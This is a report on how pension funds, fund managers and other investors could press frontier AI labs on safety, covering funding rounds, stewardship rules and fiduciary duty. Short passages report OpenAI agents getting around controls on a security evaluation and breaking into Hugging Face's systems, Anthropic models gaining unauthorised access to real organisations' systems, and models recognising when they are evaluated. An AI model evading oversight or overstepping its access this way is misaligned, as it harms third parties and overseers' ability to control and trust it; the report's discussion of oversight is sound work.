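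The government appointed a committee to review the rules on 7 November 2025, and it reported on 15 October 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, describes the main proposals:

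- Norges Bank would generally try to influence a company first and keep exclusion in reserve.
- The Council on Ethics would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would choose.
- The fund could hold some makers of nuclear weapons from allied countries, which would make several excluded American and European defence companies eligible again.
- The fund would continue to publish its exclusions and the reasons for them.

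The committee was partly responding to the fund's growth and a more difficult political climate. The Norwegian government's March white paper, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), acknowledges a risk that other countries might see the fund as an instrument of Norwegian foreign policy. The committee's report is only advice. LO (2026), Norway's trade union confederation, says Stoltenberg has told it that the new framework will apply from 2027 and be based on the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines.

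The proposals would bring Norway closer to the usual escalation ladder and to conditional investment. Norges Bank could ask a company to change and exclude it only if the company refused. But the bank would also have more room to back down. A company that is important to the fund's returns or backed by a powerful government might reasonably doubt that the bank would ever exclude it.

The fund generally can't buy unlisted shares unless the company plans to list, so its exclusions matter more for Anthropic and SpaceX than for most private labs. If the fund excluded Anthropic now, it would sell any shares it held to other investors. Anthropic would lose no money directly, but the fund's published reasons for the exclusion could hurt Anthropic's reputation.

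### OpenAI's autumn funding round

Declining new shares has a more direct effect, and OpenAI's latest round indicates the amounts involved. The company set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It scaled back when AI shares fell, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. By 6 November 2026 it had received about $11 billion from investors including Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price, and the round could still grow to $20 billion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* put the total at $15 billion a few days later, citing CNBC.

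A pension fund that refused to invest $100 million would have removed a third of 1% of the original $30 billion, or two-thirds of 1% of the $15 billion. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That is nearly $120 million a day, more than the fund would have invested.

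If investors offer more money than OpenAI is seeking, refusals reduce the amount it raises only to the extent that they exceed the surplus. The table assumes a $15 billion target and compares a round with no surplus to one in which investors have offered $20 billion.

| Amount refused | Number of funds refusing $100 million each | Share of round lost if investors offered $15 billion | Share lost if they offered $20 billion | Days of operating loss the amount would cover |
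|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 | 0.7% | 0% | Less than 1 |
| $1 billion | 10 | 6.7% | 0% | 8 |
| $5 billion | 50 | 33% | 0% | 42 |
| $10 billion | 100 | 67% | 33% | 84 |

With a $5 billion surplus in the round, 50 funds could refuse without reducing the amount OpenAI raises, and 65 would have to refuse to reduce it by a tenth. OpenAI can also look for replacement investors. It was working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and ordinary savers, and investors from the United Arab Emirates had joined the round.

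Even when nobody replaces the money, the lab doesn't lose the full amount, because it keeps the shares it would have sold. But it may have to sell other shares at a lower price. OpenAI sold 1.2% of itself for $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, whereas at $1.4 trillion it would have sold about 1.07%. Existing shareholders bore the difference, worth about $1.6 billion. OpenAI also went without the other $15 billion it had sought.

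Investors' caution reduced the size of OpenAI's funding round, but it probably put no pressure on the company to improve safety. The reports attribute the smaller round to falling AI shares and doubts about spending on data centres. A lab that can't raise enough money for those reasons will try to cut costs or increase revenue, and might release models sooner. A coalition that wanted outside testing would have to tell OpenAI that it would invest only if the testing took place.

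A few very large backers could do far more by refusing new money than a coalition of pension funds could. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Those commitments made up $110 billion of a round that eventually reached $122 billion, so OpenAI would still have had 90% of the money if every other investor had refused.

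Losing Nvidia, Amazon or SoftBank as an investor would have hurt OpenAI, much as WeWork's founder lost control when his company ran out of funders. These three companies have the most power to set safety conditions, but they also have strong reasons not to slow OpenAI down. Nvidia sells the chips that labs need and Amazon sells computing power, so both benefit when OpenAI expands. SoftBank has put about $65 billion into OpenAI in total, and a public dispute could reduce the value of that stake.

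### Influence before the money arrives

The Financial Reporting Council suggests that investors in private assets have the most influence before they invest. If so, an investor's strongest step at a private lab, refusing to invest, comes first. ShareAction puts refusing to buy new shares fourth, after letters, public criticism and votes, but a new investor in a lab has to decide whether to refuse before it has tried any of those. If it invests without conditions, it may have nothing stronger than a letter until the lab needs money again.

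The FRC's examples involve investors with more power than a small shareholder in a lab. Landlords can set conditions in a lease. Arcus Infrastructure Partners acquired EZE, a German operator of electric car chargers, in June 2024 and put two representatives on its board. By December they were working together on an environmental and social policy. A fund that buys a thousandth of OpenAI can't do this, and in an oversubscribed round OpenAI can sell the fund's allocation to someone else.

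Investors can ask for better terms each time a lab raises money. OpenAI raised money in March 2026 and again in November, when it was still losing more than it earned. Investors who had accepted weak terms in the spring could have asked for better ones in the autumn. They may have few such chances left, because OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027. After that, most people who buy its shares will pay other shareholders rather than the company, though it could still sell new shares.

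A listing is also a primary sale, often a very large one. Before Anthropic's listing, CNBC expected strategic partners such as Nvidia and Google to provide about $26 billion of the proceeds, according to Asianet Newsable. That would be nearly a third of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised. Large partners can negotiate the terms of such a commitment, but someone who orders shares through a broker can only accept them or stay out.

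Investors who want conditions also need to ask early. ShareAction notes that well-known companies can sell bonds within a day, so bondholders have to state their expectations well before the sale. Private share sales usually take longer, but a fund that first mentions outside testing when the final documents arrive will probably be too late. The lead investor typically negotiates the main terms, so a pension fund would do better to win over that investor beforehand than to withhold its own $100 million at the end.

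## Pension funds that hold a lab through a fund manager

Many pension funds with money in a private lab never take part in a funding round themselves, but invest through a venture fund run by a fund manager. As a limited partner, the pension fund promises a sum to the venture fund, and the manager, called the general partner, calls for the money over several years and decides what to buy. Because the venture fund is the lab's shareholder, the pension fund has no vote at the lab and no right to inspect its records, and the lab may not know that the pension fund exists.

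Limited partners have little say as long as the general partner keeps to the agreed strategy and restrictions, according to *Removing a fund's manager*, a guide for investors by the law firm CMS. In many places, a limited partner that helps to run a fund can also become liable for its debts, though giving advice normally doesn't create that risk. A pension fund worried about a lab therefore has to press the general partner and hope that the general partner will press the lab.

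### What a limited partner can do

| Step | What the pension fund needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the general partner questions | A contact there | The general partner may know little, or may have promised the lab secrecy |
| Send a formal letter with a deadline | Nothing more | The general partner can ignore it |
| Go to the advisory committee | A seat, or a member willing to raise the matter | The committee mostly deals with conflicts of interest and valuations |
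| Use an excuse right to stay out of a purchase | A clause agreed before it committed its money | The clause does not cover shares the fund already owns |
| Refuse to commit to the next fund | Nothing more | The general partner may have plenty of other investors |
| Sell its interest in the fund | A buyer, and usually the general partner's consent | It gives up every company in the fund |
| Remove the general partner | Votes from most of the other limited partners | Removal is slow, expensive and very rare |

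An advisory committee is a small group of limited partners, usually the larger ones, that the general partner consults. It can't order the general partner to sell a company, but several important clients hear any question asked there.

Excuse rights usually appear in a side letter, a private agreement between the general partner and one investor. Phoenix, a British insurer and pension provider, uses side letters to secure minimum safeguards in its private-market investments, according to the Financial Reporting Council's guide to the 2026 Code. A pension fund has to negotiate an excuse right before it commits to the venture fund, when it may not know whether that fund will buy into a lab.

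Refusing to invest in a manager's next fund is probably the strongest step a limited partner can take alone. Managers raise a new fund every few years and rely on existing limited partners to return. If a manager charges 2% a year, a $200 million commitment brings in about $4 million a year in fees. The manager will compare that income with what it might lose by annoying the lab, such as a place in the next funding round. A manager known for getting into popular rounds can probably replace a limited partner who leaves.

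Limited partners can sometimes remove a general partner, but the terms favour the manager. CMS explains that a majority can often remove one for "cause", which usually means insolvency, fraud, gross negligence or something similarly serious. A court or tribunal generally has to confirm the cause first. Investors can remove a manager without cause only if they negotiated that right, and doing so typically takes a supermajority. The departing manager then keeps most or all of its share of the profits and may collect up to two years' fees. Holding shares in a lab with a poor safety record would not count as cause under terms like these.

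Novalpina Capital, a European private equity firm, is a rare example of a manager that lost its fund. It had bought a stake in NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. In July 2019 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, wrote about NSO to one of Novalpina's limited partners, a public pension fund in South Yorkshire. The pension fund's director, George Graham (2019), replied the next day in *Letter on Behalf of Citizen Lab to South Yorkshire Pensions Authority* that he had raised the concerns with Novalpina, was content with the steps it was taking and would monitor them.

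Two years later, 99.6% of the voting limited partners backed Novalpina's removal. The vote is weak evidence that limited partners will act over harm to the public, because Novalpina's founders had fallen out and investors had good financial reasons to step in. Changing managers also didn't solve the problem of access, since months after the vote the replacement reportedly still lacked the Israeli government's clearance to see sensitive information about NSO (OPB, *Oregon treasury seeks clarity in controversial investment*, 2021).

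### Special-purpose vehicles

Investors in a special-purpose vehicle have even fewer ways to apply pressure. The vehicle holds only the lab, which they chose when they bought in, so an excuse right would be pointless. It may have no advisory committee, and its organiser may not plan another vehicle that investors could refuse to join.

Some vehicles own an interest in another vehicle instead of shares in the lab. An investor with a question about safety then has to go through two or more organisers, each of whom collects fees and may never have spoken to the lab. Investors also risk owning less than they think. OpenAI warned in August 2025 that it would not recognise stakes that changed hands without its consent, including through such vehicles. An investor with a doubtful stake therefore has a good reason not to complain, because complaining could draw the lab's attention to it.

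### CalSTRS and the gunmaker

The California State Teachers' Retirement System (CalSTRS) spent two and a half years trying to get out of Freedom Group, a gunmaker it held through a general partner, the private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management, which controlled the company. Freedom Group, later renamed Remington Outdoor, made the rifle used to kill 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012.

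CalSTRS got a quick response at first. On 17 December, three days after the shooting, it said it was reviewing its $751.4 million investment with Cerberus, according to IBTimes UK. Cerberus then announced that it would sell the gunmaker and return the money to investors. CalSTRS was a valuable client, and the shooting had drawn national attention.

But Cerberus could not find a buyer. *California teachers still own Bushmaster rifle maker* (Primack, 2014) reported that potential buyers found Freedom Group too controversial and too big. Gunmakers then lost value, and Freedom Group recalled about a million weapons. In November 2014, Fortune's *California teachers still own rifle maker nearly two years after Newtown massacre* (2014) still described limited partners like CalSTRS as "unwilling investors".

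The following spring, California's treasurer, John Chiang, added political pressure by asking for Cerberus's leaders to attend a CalSTRS meeting, according to Reuters' *California Treasurer urges CalSTRS divestment from assault weapon manufacturer* (2015). On 15 May, Cerberus told limited partners that it would move the gunmaker into a new entity. The partners had about a month to choose between keeping their stakes and selling them to that entity, according to SGB Media. This finally gave CalSTRS a way to sell. Its chief executive, Jack Ehnes, said the pension fund had "exhausted every effort" but that a limited partner "possesses very limited rights".

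CalSTRS sold its $3 million of listed gun shares within months of deciding to divest. Exiting the private stake took far longer, even though conditions were unusually favourable. CalSTRS had a large sum with Cerberus, Cerberus controlled the gunmaker, and both investors wanted to sell. The World (2013) reported that CalSTRS put its indirect share of the company at 2.4%, but that it could have been as high as 6.67%. A typical limited partner's share of a frontier lab is thousands of times smaller, and its general partner doesn't control the lab.

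CalSTRS's request was also simpler than a demand for safer conduct, because it wanted its money out. The gunmaker stayed in business with Cerberus and company executives among its owners. The more lasting result was that CalSTRS now writes terms into new private equity agreements that exclude the firearms it has decided to avoid and let it opt out if a manager buys them anyway. A pension fund could ask for a similar clause on frontier labs, or a milder one that lets it opt out only if a lab has refused outside testing.

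### What Principle 5 asks

The FRC counts a limited partner that invests through a general partner as using an external manager. Principle 5 of the 2026 Code therefore covers it:

> Signatories integrate stewardship considerations into their selection and oversight of external managers.

Signatories explain how stewardship affected their choice of managers and the contracts they awarded, and how they engaged with and monitored those managers. If they had cause to escalate with a manager, they also explain how and why, and what progress they made. In its June 2025 draft guidance, the FRC suggested that signatories briefly describe what happened and say whether they have resolved it. The FRC finalised the guidance that October, with amendments (FRC, 2025).

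In its response to the draft guidance, the PRI (2025) said the FRC was setting "a relatively low bar" for stewardship in private markets. The PRI wanted the guidance to say what might follow if escalation with a manager fails, such as withdrawing money from that manager. A limited partner usually can't withdraw money from a venture fund before the fund winds up, so the closest it can come is declining to invest in the manager's next fund.

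The PRI also suggested examples of private equity stewardship, including training for companies and help with hiring specialists. These suit a firm that owns most of a small manufacturer, but a venture fund with a very small stake in OpenAI is unlikely to train OpenAI's safety staff.

Whether a signatory reports on Principle 5 depends on how it manages its money. As a guideline, the FRC says that signatories that directly manage 10% or more of their assets would report on engagement (Principle 3), and those that manage 10% or more through external managers would report on overseeing them (Principle 5). The FRC says the figure is not a strict rule. In its one-page summary, the FRC does not expect a response on activities that represent "10% or less" of assets, so the two versions differ only for a signatory at exactly 10%.

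The 10% is measured against the signatory's whole portfolio, regardless of how much of a company the signatory owns. A stake held through a venture fund always counts as externally managed, however large it is.

| Assets managed directly | Assets managed externally, including the lab stake | Expected to report on engagement? | Expected to report on managers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | Yes | No |
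| 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 95% | No | Yes |

A pension fund in the top row could leave out its venture managers, though the FRC encourages it to explain why. A fund in either of the other two rows has to report on its managers but can choose which ones to discuss. The FRC does not require disclosure fund by fund. In its *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet*, it asks for case studies that are "broadly representative" of the types of asset a signatory holds, and these need not compromise confidentiality.

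Suppose a pension fund has $40 billion, half of it with external managers, and $10 million of that half is in a lab, or 0.025% of the pension fund's assets. The pension fund could give a fair picture of its stewardship without mentioning the lab, by describing how it questioned a property manager about energy use and a private equity manager about working conditions. It might also discuss AI at length, because every signatory reports on market-wide risks under Principle 2 and the draft guidance lists AI among them. A reader would still not learn that the pension fund owned part of a company creating that risk.

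The FRC's timetable adds another gap. The FRC will resume assessing existing signatories' reports in 2027, after a lenient transition year in 2026, according to its *How to report on the UK Stewardship Code 2026*. A pension fund that reported in spring 2026 would not normally cover that July's events until its 2027 report.

### The July 2026 incident worked through

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the controls on an internal security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

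Suppose a pension fund has committed $200 million to a venture fund that places 5% of its money in OpenAI. The pension fund's exposure is $10 million, or about 0.0007% of the company at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI sought that autumn. If the venture fund has $4 billion, its whole stake in OpenAI is worth $200 million, or about 0.014%. The general partner is a very small shareholder too, and OpenAI may give it little more than a polite reply.

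The pension fund could follow the example of Hamilton Lane, an investment firm described in the Financial Reporting Council's guide. In 2024 Hamilton Lane learned that runoff from a factory might have contaminated streams and soil with harmful chemicals, and it asked the general partner about it. The general partner replied that the plant had stopped using one chemical more than ten years earlier and kept its discharge of another within its permit. Hamilton Lane had asked the right party promptly and was satisfied with the reply, but the published account mentions no independent check of the answer.

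At OpenAI, a general partner's summary would probably add little to the company's own long public report. The pension fund would learn more by asking what the general partner itself knew and did. It could start with four questions:

- How much of OpenAI does the fund own, and does it hold the shares directly or through another vehicle?
- What information is OpenAI obliged to give the fund, and did the fund hear about the incident before the public did?
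- Has the general partner spoken to OpenAI about it, and with whom?
- Does it plan to buy more shares, and what would make it decline?

A pension fund could draw further questions from OpenAI's report for the general partner to pass on. An internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp their importance. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who must respond to such signs and who can stop a training run or approve its restart. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during training and evaluations that involve tool use. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The general partner could ask whether all of this is in force, whether anyone outside OpenAI has checked, and how often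 staff have paused a run.

A realistic timetable would follow the dates of disclosure and the lab's need for money. The deadlines here are illustrative.

| Deadline | Whom to ask | Request | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure | The pension fund's usual contact at the general partner | Answers to the four questions | Write to the senior partners |
| 11 September, about two weeks after OpenAI's report | The senior partners, by formal letter | Put the further questions to OpenAI and report back within a month | Contact other limited partners and the advisory committee |
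| Mid-October, before the venture fund buys more shares | The advisory committee | A promise to seek answers about serious incidents before investing again | Use an excuse right for the new purchase, if the pension fund has one |
| Before committing to the next fund | The general partner | A side letter with an excuse right and a duty to report serious incidents | Decline to commit and explain why |

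The October deadline matters most for influence over OpenAI, which had received about $11 billion of new money by 6 November. A general partner that was still deciding whether to invest had a reason to ask questions and a chance of getting answers. The pension fund would have lost that chance if it had waited for an annual review. LGPS Central, which invests for British local government pension funds, examines each private-market manager's practices in depth only about every three years, or more often if it sees a high risk.

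The general partner might refuse to answer because of confidentiality terms. The pension fund could then ask for anything not confidential, such as whether the general partner raised the incident at all. The pension fund's own duties might stop it from criticising the general partner publicly. Oregon's treasury, which had invested in Novalpina, cited confidentiality and its obligations as a limited partner when journalists asked what investors were saying about NSO, according to The Independent's *Oregon examines spyware investment amid controversy*.

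Selling its interest in the venture fund would be a poor response to a refusal, because the pension fund would have to give up $190 million of other investments to get rid of $10 million in OpenAI. If a buyer paid 5% less than the interest was worth, the pension fund would lose $10 million, as much as its OpenAI stake is worth. Declining to invest in the general partner's next fund costs less and hurts the general partner more, though neither step would affect OpenAI much.

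A direct private holder could put the same questions to OpenAI itself and might have a contractual or legal right to some of the records. A Microsoft shareholder could vote against the company's directors or file a resolution about how Microsoft checks OpenAI's models before selling them. The limited partner can do neither, but its fund manager will probably want the partner's money again. So the partner can reasonably expect the manager to ask about safety before buying more of a lab, even if the lab gives no satisfactory answer.

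## Whether more investor influence would make labs safer

A pension fund that asks its manager to question a lab about safety assumes that labs would be safer if they listened to investors more. There is a serious argument that they would be more dangerous:

- OpenAI and Anthropic have mission bodies to stop investors from pushing them towards profit at the public's expense.
- Investors earn more when a lab grows faster, and safety work often slows it down.
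- Investors who escalate more effectively will therefore tend to make these labs less safe.

The argument is weaker if the mission bodies don't restrain the labs anyway, or if investors lose more from a lab's accidents than they gain from its growth.

### Whether the mission bodies restrain the labs

The labs defend their structures as protection against commercial pressure. OpenAI promised two attorneys general that its directors would ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have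 no financial stake in the company, so they don't lose money if a delay lowers the share price.

Some academics doubt that this will be enough. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to account. The Trust chooses three of its four directors freely. It nominates the fourth, who may have the deciding vote, but the board's nominations committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

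thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the prospectus as playing down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. A column in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) highlights Anthropic's warning that it cannot assure investors it will achieve its purpose. That is weaker evidence, because companies put such disclaimers in every prospectus.

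If the critics are right, investors can't do much damage by weakening the mission bodies, but they could still add to the commercial pressure on the labs. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. Anthropic has enough cash to afford a delay, but it needs to grow quickly whoever holds the votes.

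The objection also applies much less to SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, which have no mission body whose job is to protect the public. Outside shareholders who gained influence there would take it from the founders, which might or might not improve safety.

### Why investors may prefer speed

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that investors "have priced speed, not risk". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's stock less because the company must balance their interests against humanity's. The shares opened about 34% above the offer price on their first day, so there was no obvious discount.

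Shareholders also have a reason to accept more risk than the public would. They keep the profits if a gamble works, but can lose no more than their stake if it fails. For example, a lab worth $1 trillion might be about to release a model, with a 99% chance that the release adds $100 billion to the lab's value and a 1% chance that it does $20 trillion of harm and bankrupts the lab.

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Result |
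|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's shareholders | $99 billion | $10 billion | Gain of $89 billion |
| Everyone, including the shareholders | $99 billion | $200 billion | Loss of $101 billion |

With these invented numbers, shareholders with no other interests would favour the release even though it is a terrible bet for the world. thezvi observes that if Anthropic's AI killed everyone, its stock and its bonds would "perform identically", so an investor choosing between the two has no financial reason to consider the risk of extinction.

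### What a universal owner would want

The main reply to the objection is that large pension funds and index funds do have other interests, because they are "universal owners", investors that own a slice of nearly the whole market. If a lab's model helps criminals attack banks and hospitals, a universal owner loses money on its bank and hospital shares. It should therefore want more care from the lab than the lab's other shareholders want.

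A fund with 1% of its assets in labs and 50% in other shares would lose 0.1% of its assets if a delay for safety testing cut the labs' value by 10%. The fund would still gain overall if the delay reduced the expected loss on its other shares by more than 0.2% of their value, since those shares make up half the fund. It would break even if the delay cut the chance of a 10% market fall by two percentage points, or the chance of a 50% crash by 0.4 points.

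The result depends heavily on how much of the fund the delay would hurt. Seven large companies with close ties to AI make up about 35% of the S&P 500 index of American shares, according to Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026). If the fund's shares matched that index, about 18% of its assets would be in those companies.

| Investor | In companies that lose from the delay | In other shares | Cost if the first group falls 10% | Expected loss the delay must prevent on other shares |
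|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified fund, if only labs fall | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| The same fund, if all seven companies fall | 18% | 33% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Fund that holds only AI companies | 100% | None | 10% | No amount is enough |

The middle row is an extreme case, since one lab's delay would be very unlikely to reduce Apple's value by 10%. If the seven companies fell by 1%, the delay would need to prevent an expected loss of about 0.55%. But an investor who owns the whole market can still have a large financial stake in fast AI development.

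Delay can also hurt the companies that use AI. If it postponed productivity gains worth 0.3% of the other shares' value, the fund in the first row would need the delay to prevent a loss of 0.5% instead of 0.2%. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that big companies now use these systems for lending, hiring and diagnosis, so a serious fault in a widely used model could harm much of a portfolio at once.

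Universal owners, whose portfolios span the whole market, also have little say at the labs. Coffee argues in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism* that only such investors gain from curbing the harm one company does to others, and that the typical hedge fund is too concentrated to benefit. Venture funds are also too concentrated, as are Nvidia, SoftBank and Amazon, the backers with the most influence over OpenAI's funding. Universal Asset Owners (2026) describes diversified investors as exposed to the risks of AI companies but short of votes at them.

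Investors that do have votes have been cautious. Majority Action, which campaigns for shareholders to hold boards to account, found in *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) that the largest American asset managers were "noticeably silent" on AI stewardship. It also counted 18 votes on AI proposals in 2025, eight of which won more than 20% of independent shareholders' support. So a fair number of investors were willing to press companies, but the biggest index managers, the most obvious universal owners, were not leading them.

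### Tallarita's objections

Tallarita argues in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that we should expect little from universal owners even where they have votes. He wrote about climate change, but most of his reasoning also applies to AI.

Index funds cannot influence many of the companies that do the harm, because those companies are private or have a powerful insider. Tallarita examined 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a global share index. Among those outside the United States, Canada and Britain, 94% had insiders who owned more than 20% of the shares. Frontier labs are an even clearer case, since no lab discussed here lets ordinary outside shareholders choose its board.

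Index funds also lose money only when harm reaches large companies, not when a disaster hurts people who work for small businesses or don't work at all. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. If a lab's model mainly harmed people in those regions, the funds would barely be affected.

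Tallarita's point that investors discount distant benefits matters less for AI. He considers a fund that owns 1% of the world economy and could pay now for a $1 trillion benefit in 2150. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the fund should pay up to $809 million. At 7%, which is closer to stock market rates, it should pay no more than $2 million. But people who worry about AI mostly fear harm within years. If the same benefit came in five years, the fund would pay about $9.1 billion at 2% and $7.1 billion at 7%, so even an impatient investor would care.

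His last objection concerns managers who run many funds. He simulates a cut in emissions that takes $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and adds $1.2 trillion to other companies, so an owner of the whole market gains. But State Street's energy fund loses $4.2 billion, while its S&P 500 fund, about 16 times larger, gains only $2.6 billion. The energy fund holds only companies that lose, whereas the gains are spread over thousands of companies. The results are sensitive to his assumptions, and if large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones, most of the funds he studied lose.

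The same conflict could arise over a lab. A manager might run a $10 billion fund that holds only labs and a $400 billion fund split like the diversified one above. A delay that cuts the labs' value by 10% would cost the first fund $1 billion and the second $400 million. If the delay also prevents an expected loss of 0.5% on other shares, the second fund saves $1 billion and ends up $600 million ahead. Its investors should want the delay, and the first fund's investors should oppose it.

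American law requires a manager to act for each fund's own investors, so the manager should vote the two funds' shares in opposite directions. Tallarita explains that, in practice, a central team usually decides how all the funds vote. Supporters of universal ownership welcome this because the team can consider the whole market. Tallarita replies that managers compete for clients and will hesitate to visibly reduce the value of companies those clients own.

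He also warns that people who trust index funds to deal with a problem may be less willing to support laws against it. That would be a net loss for AI safety, since a government can order a lab to do things that its shareholders can only request.

### Estimating a rare catastrophe

The calculation for the diversified fund requires an estimate of how much expected loss a delay would prevent, and nobody has a reliable one. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether the company's safety methods work, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. On that view, the expected loss on the fund's other shares is at least 10%, and a delay that removed a fiftieth of the risk would be worth the cost. Another analyst might put the risk at 0.1%, in which case even a delay that removed all of it would not be worth the cost.

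Investors have no record of AI catastrophes to help them choose between these figures, and the labs can't settle the question by testing. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. An analyst can also get almost any answer by adjusting the probability slightly, so fund managers will find a respectable estimate to support their view whether they favour delay or oppose it.

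Some investors have not thought much about such risks. Will Martindale, co-founder of the consultancy Canbury, called systemic risk "a term we bandy about without really understanding what it means", according to IPE, a pensions magazine.

### What fiduciary duty allows

Pension trustees and fund managers owe a fiduciary duty to the people whose money they look after, so they can't simply spend it on making the world safer. Whether they may ask a lab to give up profit depends on their reason. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of risk that an investor might consider, and each leads to a different answer:

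- Risk to the company itself. An investor who thinks a careless release will bring lawsuits and lost customers is protecting its stake. Fiduciary duty plainly allows this.
- Risk across the market. A universal owner may accept a loss at a lab to avoid a bigger one elsewhere. C2ES, an American climate and energy group, calls managing such risk "not a preference but an expression of fiduciary duty". The difficulty is showing that the portfolio really gains.
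- Effects on society. An investor who would accept a lower return overall so that other people are safer needs permission from its clients or beneficiaries, or some other legal basis.

The FRC's 2026 Code fits the first two reasons, because it ties stewardship to clients' interests and covers systemic risks. It does not rule out the third, because the FRC lets signatories set their own aims, as the law firm Linklaters explains. A fund whose clients have chosen to put safety ahead of some return can report on that choice. But the Code does not set out how signatories should meet their fiduciary duties, and a trustee cannot use it to justify breaching them.

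The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded in 2014 that pension trustees may act on non-financial concerns if they have good reason to think members share them and doing so does not risk significant financial detriment to the fund. The diversified fund's 0.1% loss might well meet the second condition. The first would be harder to meet, because trustees would have to find out what their members think about AI and how much they would pay to make it safer.

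### What to ask for

Several recent writers want investors to use their money more forcefully. An opinion article in Nepal News proposes that major asset owners refuse to fund AI companies that don't meet agreed oversight standards. It cites as precedent the Sullivan Principles of 1977, which set labour and civil-rights standards for American companies in South Africa. The precedent is discouraging, because Leon Sullivan renounced the principles ten years later. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) calculates that 1% of the money under management would provide about $330 billion for responsible AI, whereas one large philanthropy spent $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The paper concedes that the two sums aren't comparable, since investors expect their money back.

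Investors can avoid most of the objection by asking for information and independent checks instead of more control. For each request, they need to consider whether a selfish shareholder would have reason to support it and who would gain power from it.

| Request | Would an investor who cares only about the lab's value support it? | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | Usually | Investors, mostly at the founders' expense |
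| Delay a release | Only if the release threatens the lab itself | Nobody, but investors must judge a technical risk |
| Make the nominations committee independent of the founders | Perhaps | Independent directors, and at Anthropic probably the Trust |
| Have outsiders audit safety practices | Often, if the audit is affordable | Anyone who can act on the findings |
| Disclose serious incidents promptly | Often, though bad news may hurt the share price | Anyone who can act on the news |

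The objection applies least to independent audits and incident disclosure. Even investors who care only about profit need to know whether a lab is heading for an expensive accident. An opinion article, Institutional Investor's *AI diligence question every asset owner should be asking*, argues that investors should price frontier safety as they already price credit risk. If some investors use the information to demand faster growth, trustees, regulators, customers and employees can use it to resist them. The mission bodies keep their power and may be able to use it more effectively.

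Investors also need much less evidence to justify these requests. An audit that cost a lab 0.1% of its value would cost the diversified fund 0.001% of its assets, so it would pay for itself by preventing an expected loss of 0.002% on the other shares. At Anthropic's $1.1 trillion valuation, 0.1% is $1.1 billion, which would buy a very thorough audit. A trustee could defend that expense without taking a position on human extinction, and the manager of a specialised AI fund could justify it to clients more easily.

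One lab's disclosure can also improve safety at other labs. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Investors don't seem to have prompted either disclosure, but they could ask other labs to run the same search.

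A lab might respond to such requests with polished documents and no real change, which *AI Governance through Markets* calls "safety washing". It might also stop looking for incidents it would have to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a test for telling useful answers from vague ones. Under their test, a useful answer includes a named decision-maker, a date and a number that somebody else can measure. It also identifies a power to stop the work and says whether the lab has used or tested it. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea, but an investor can apply the test without buying anything.

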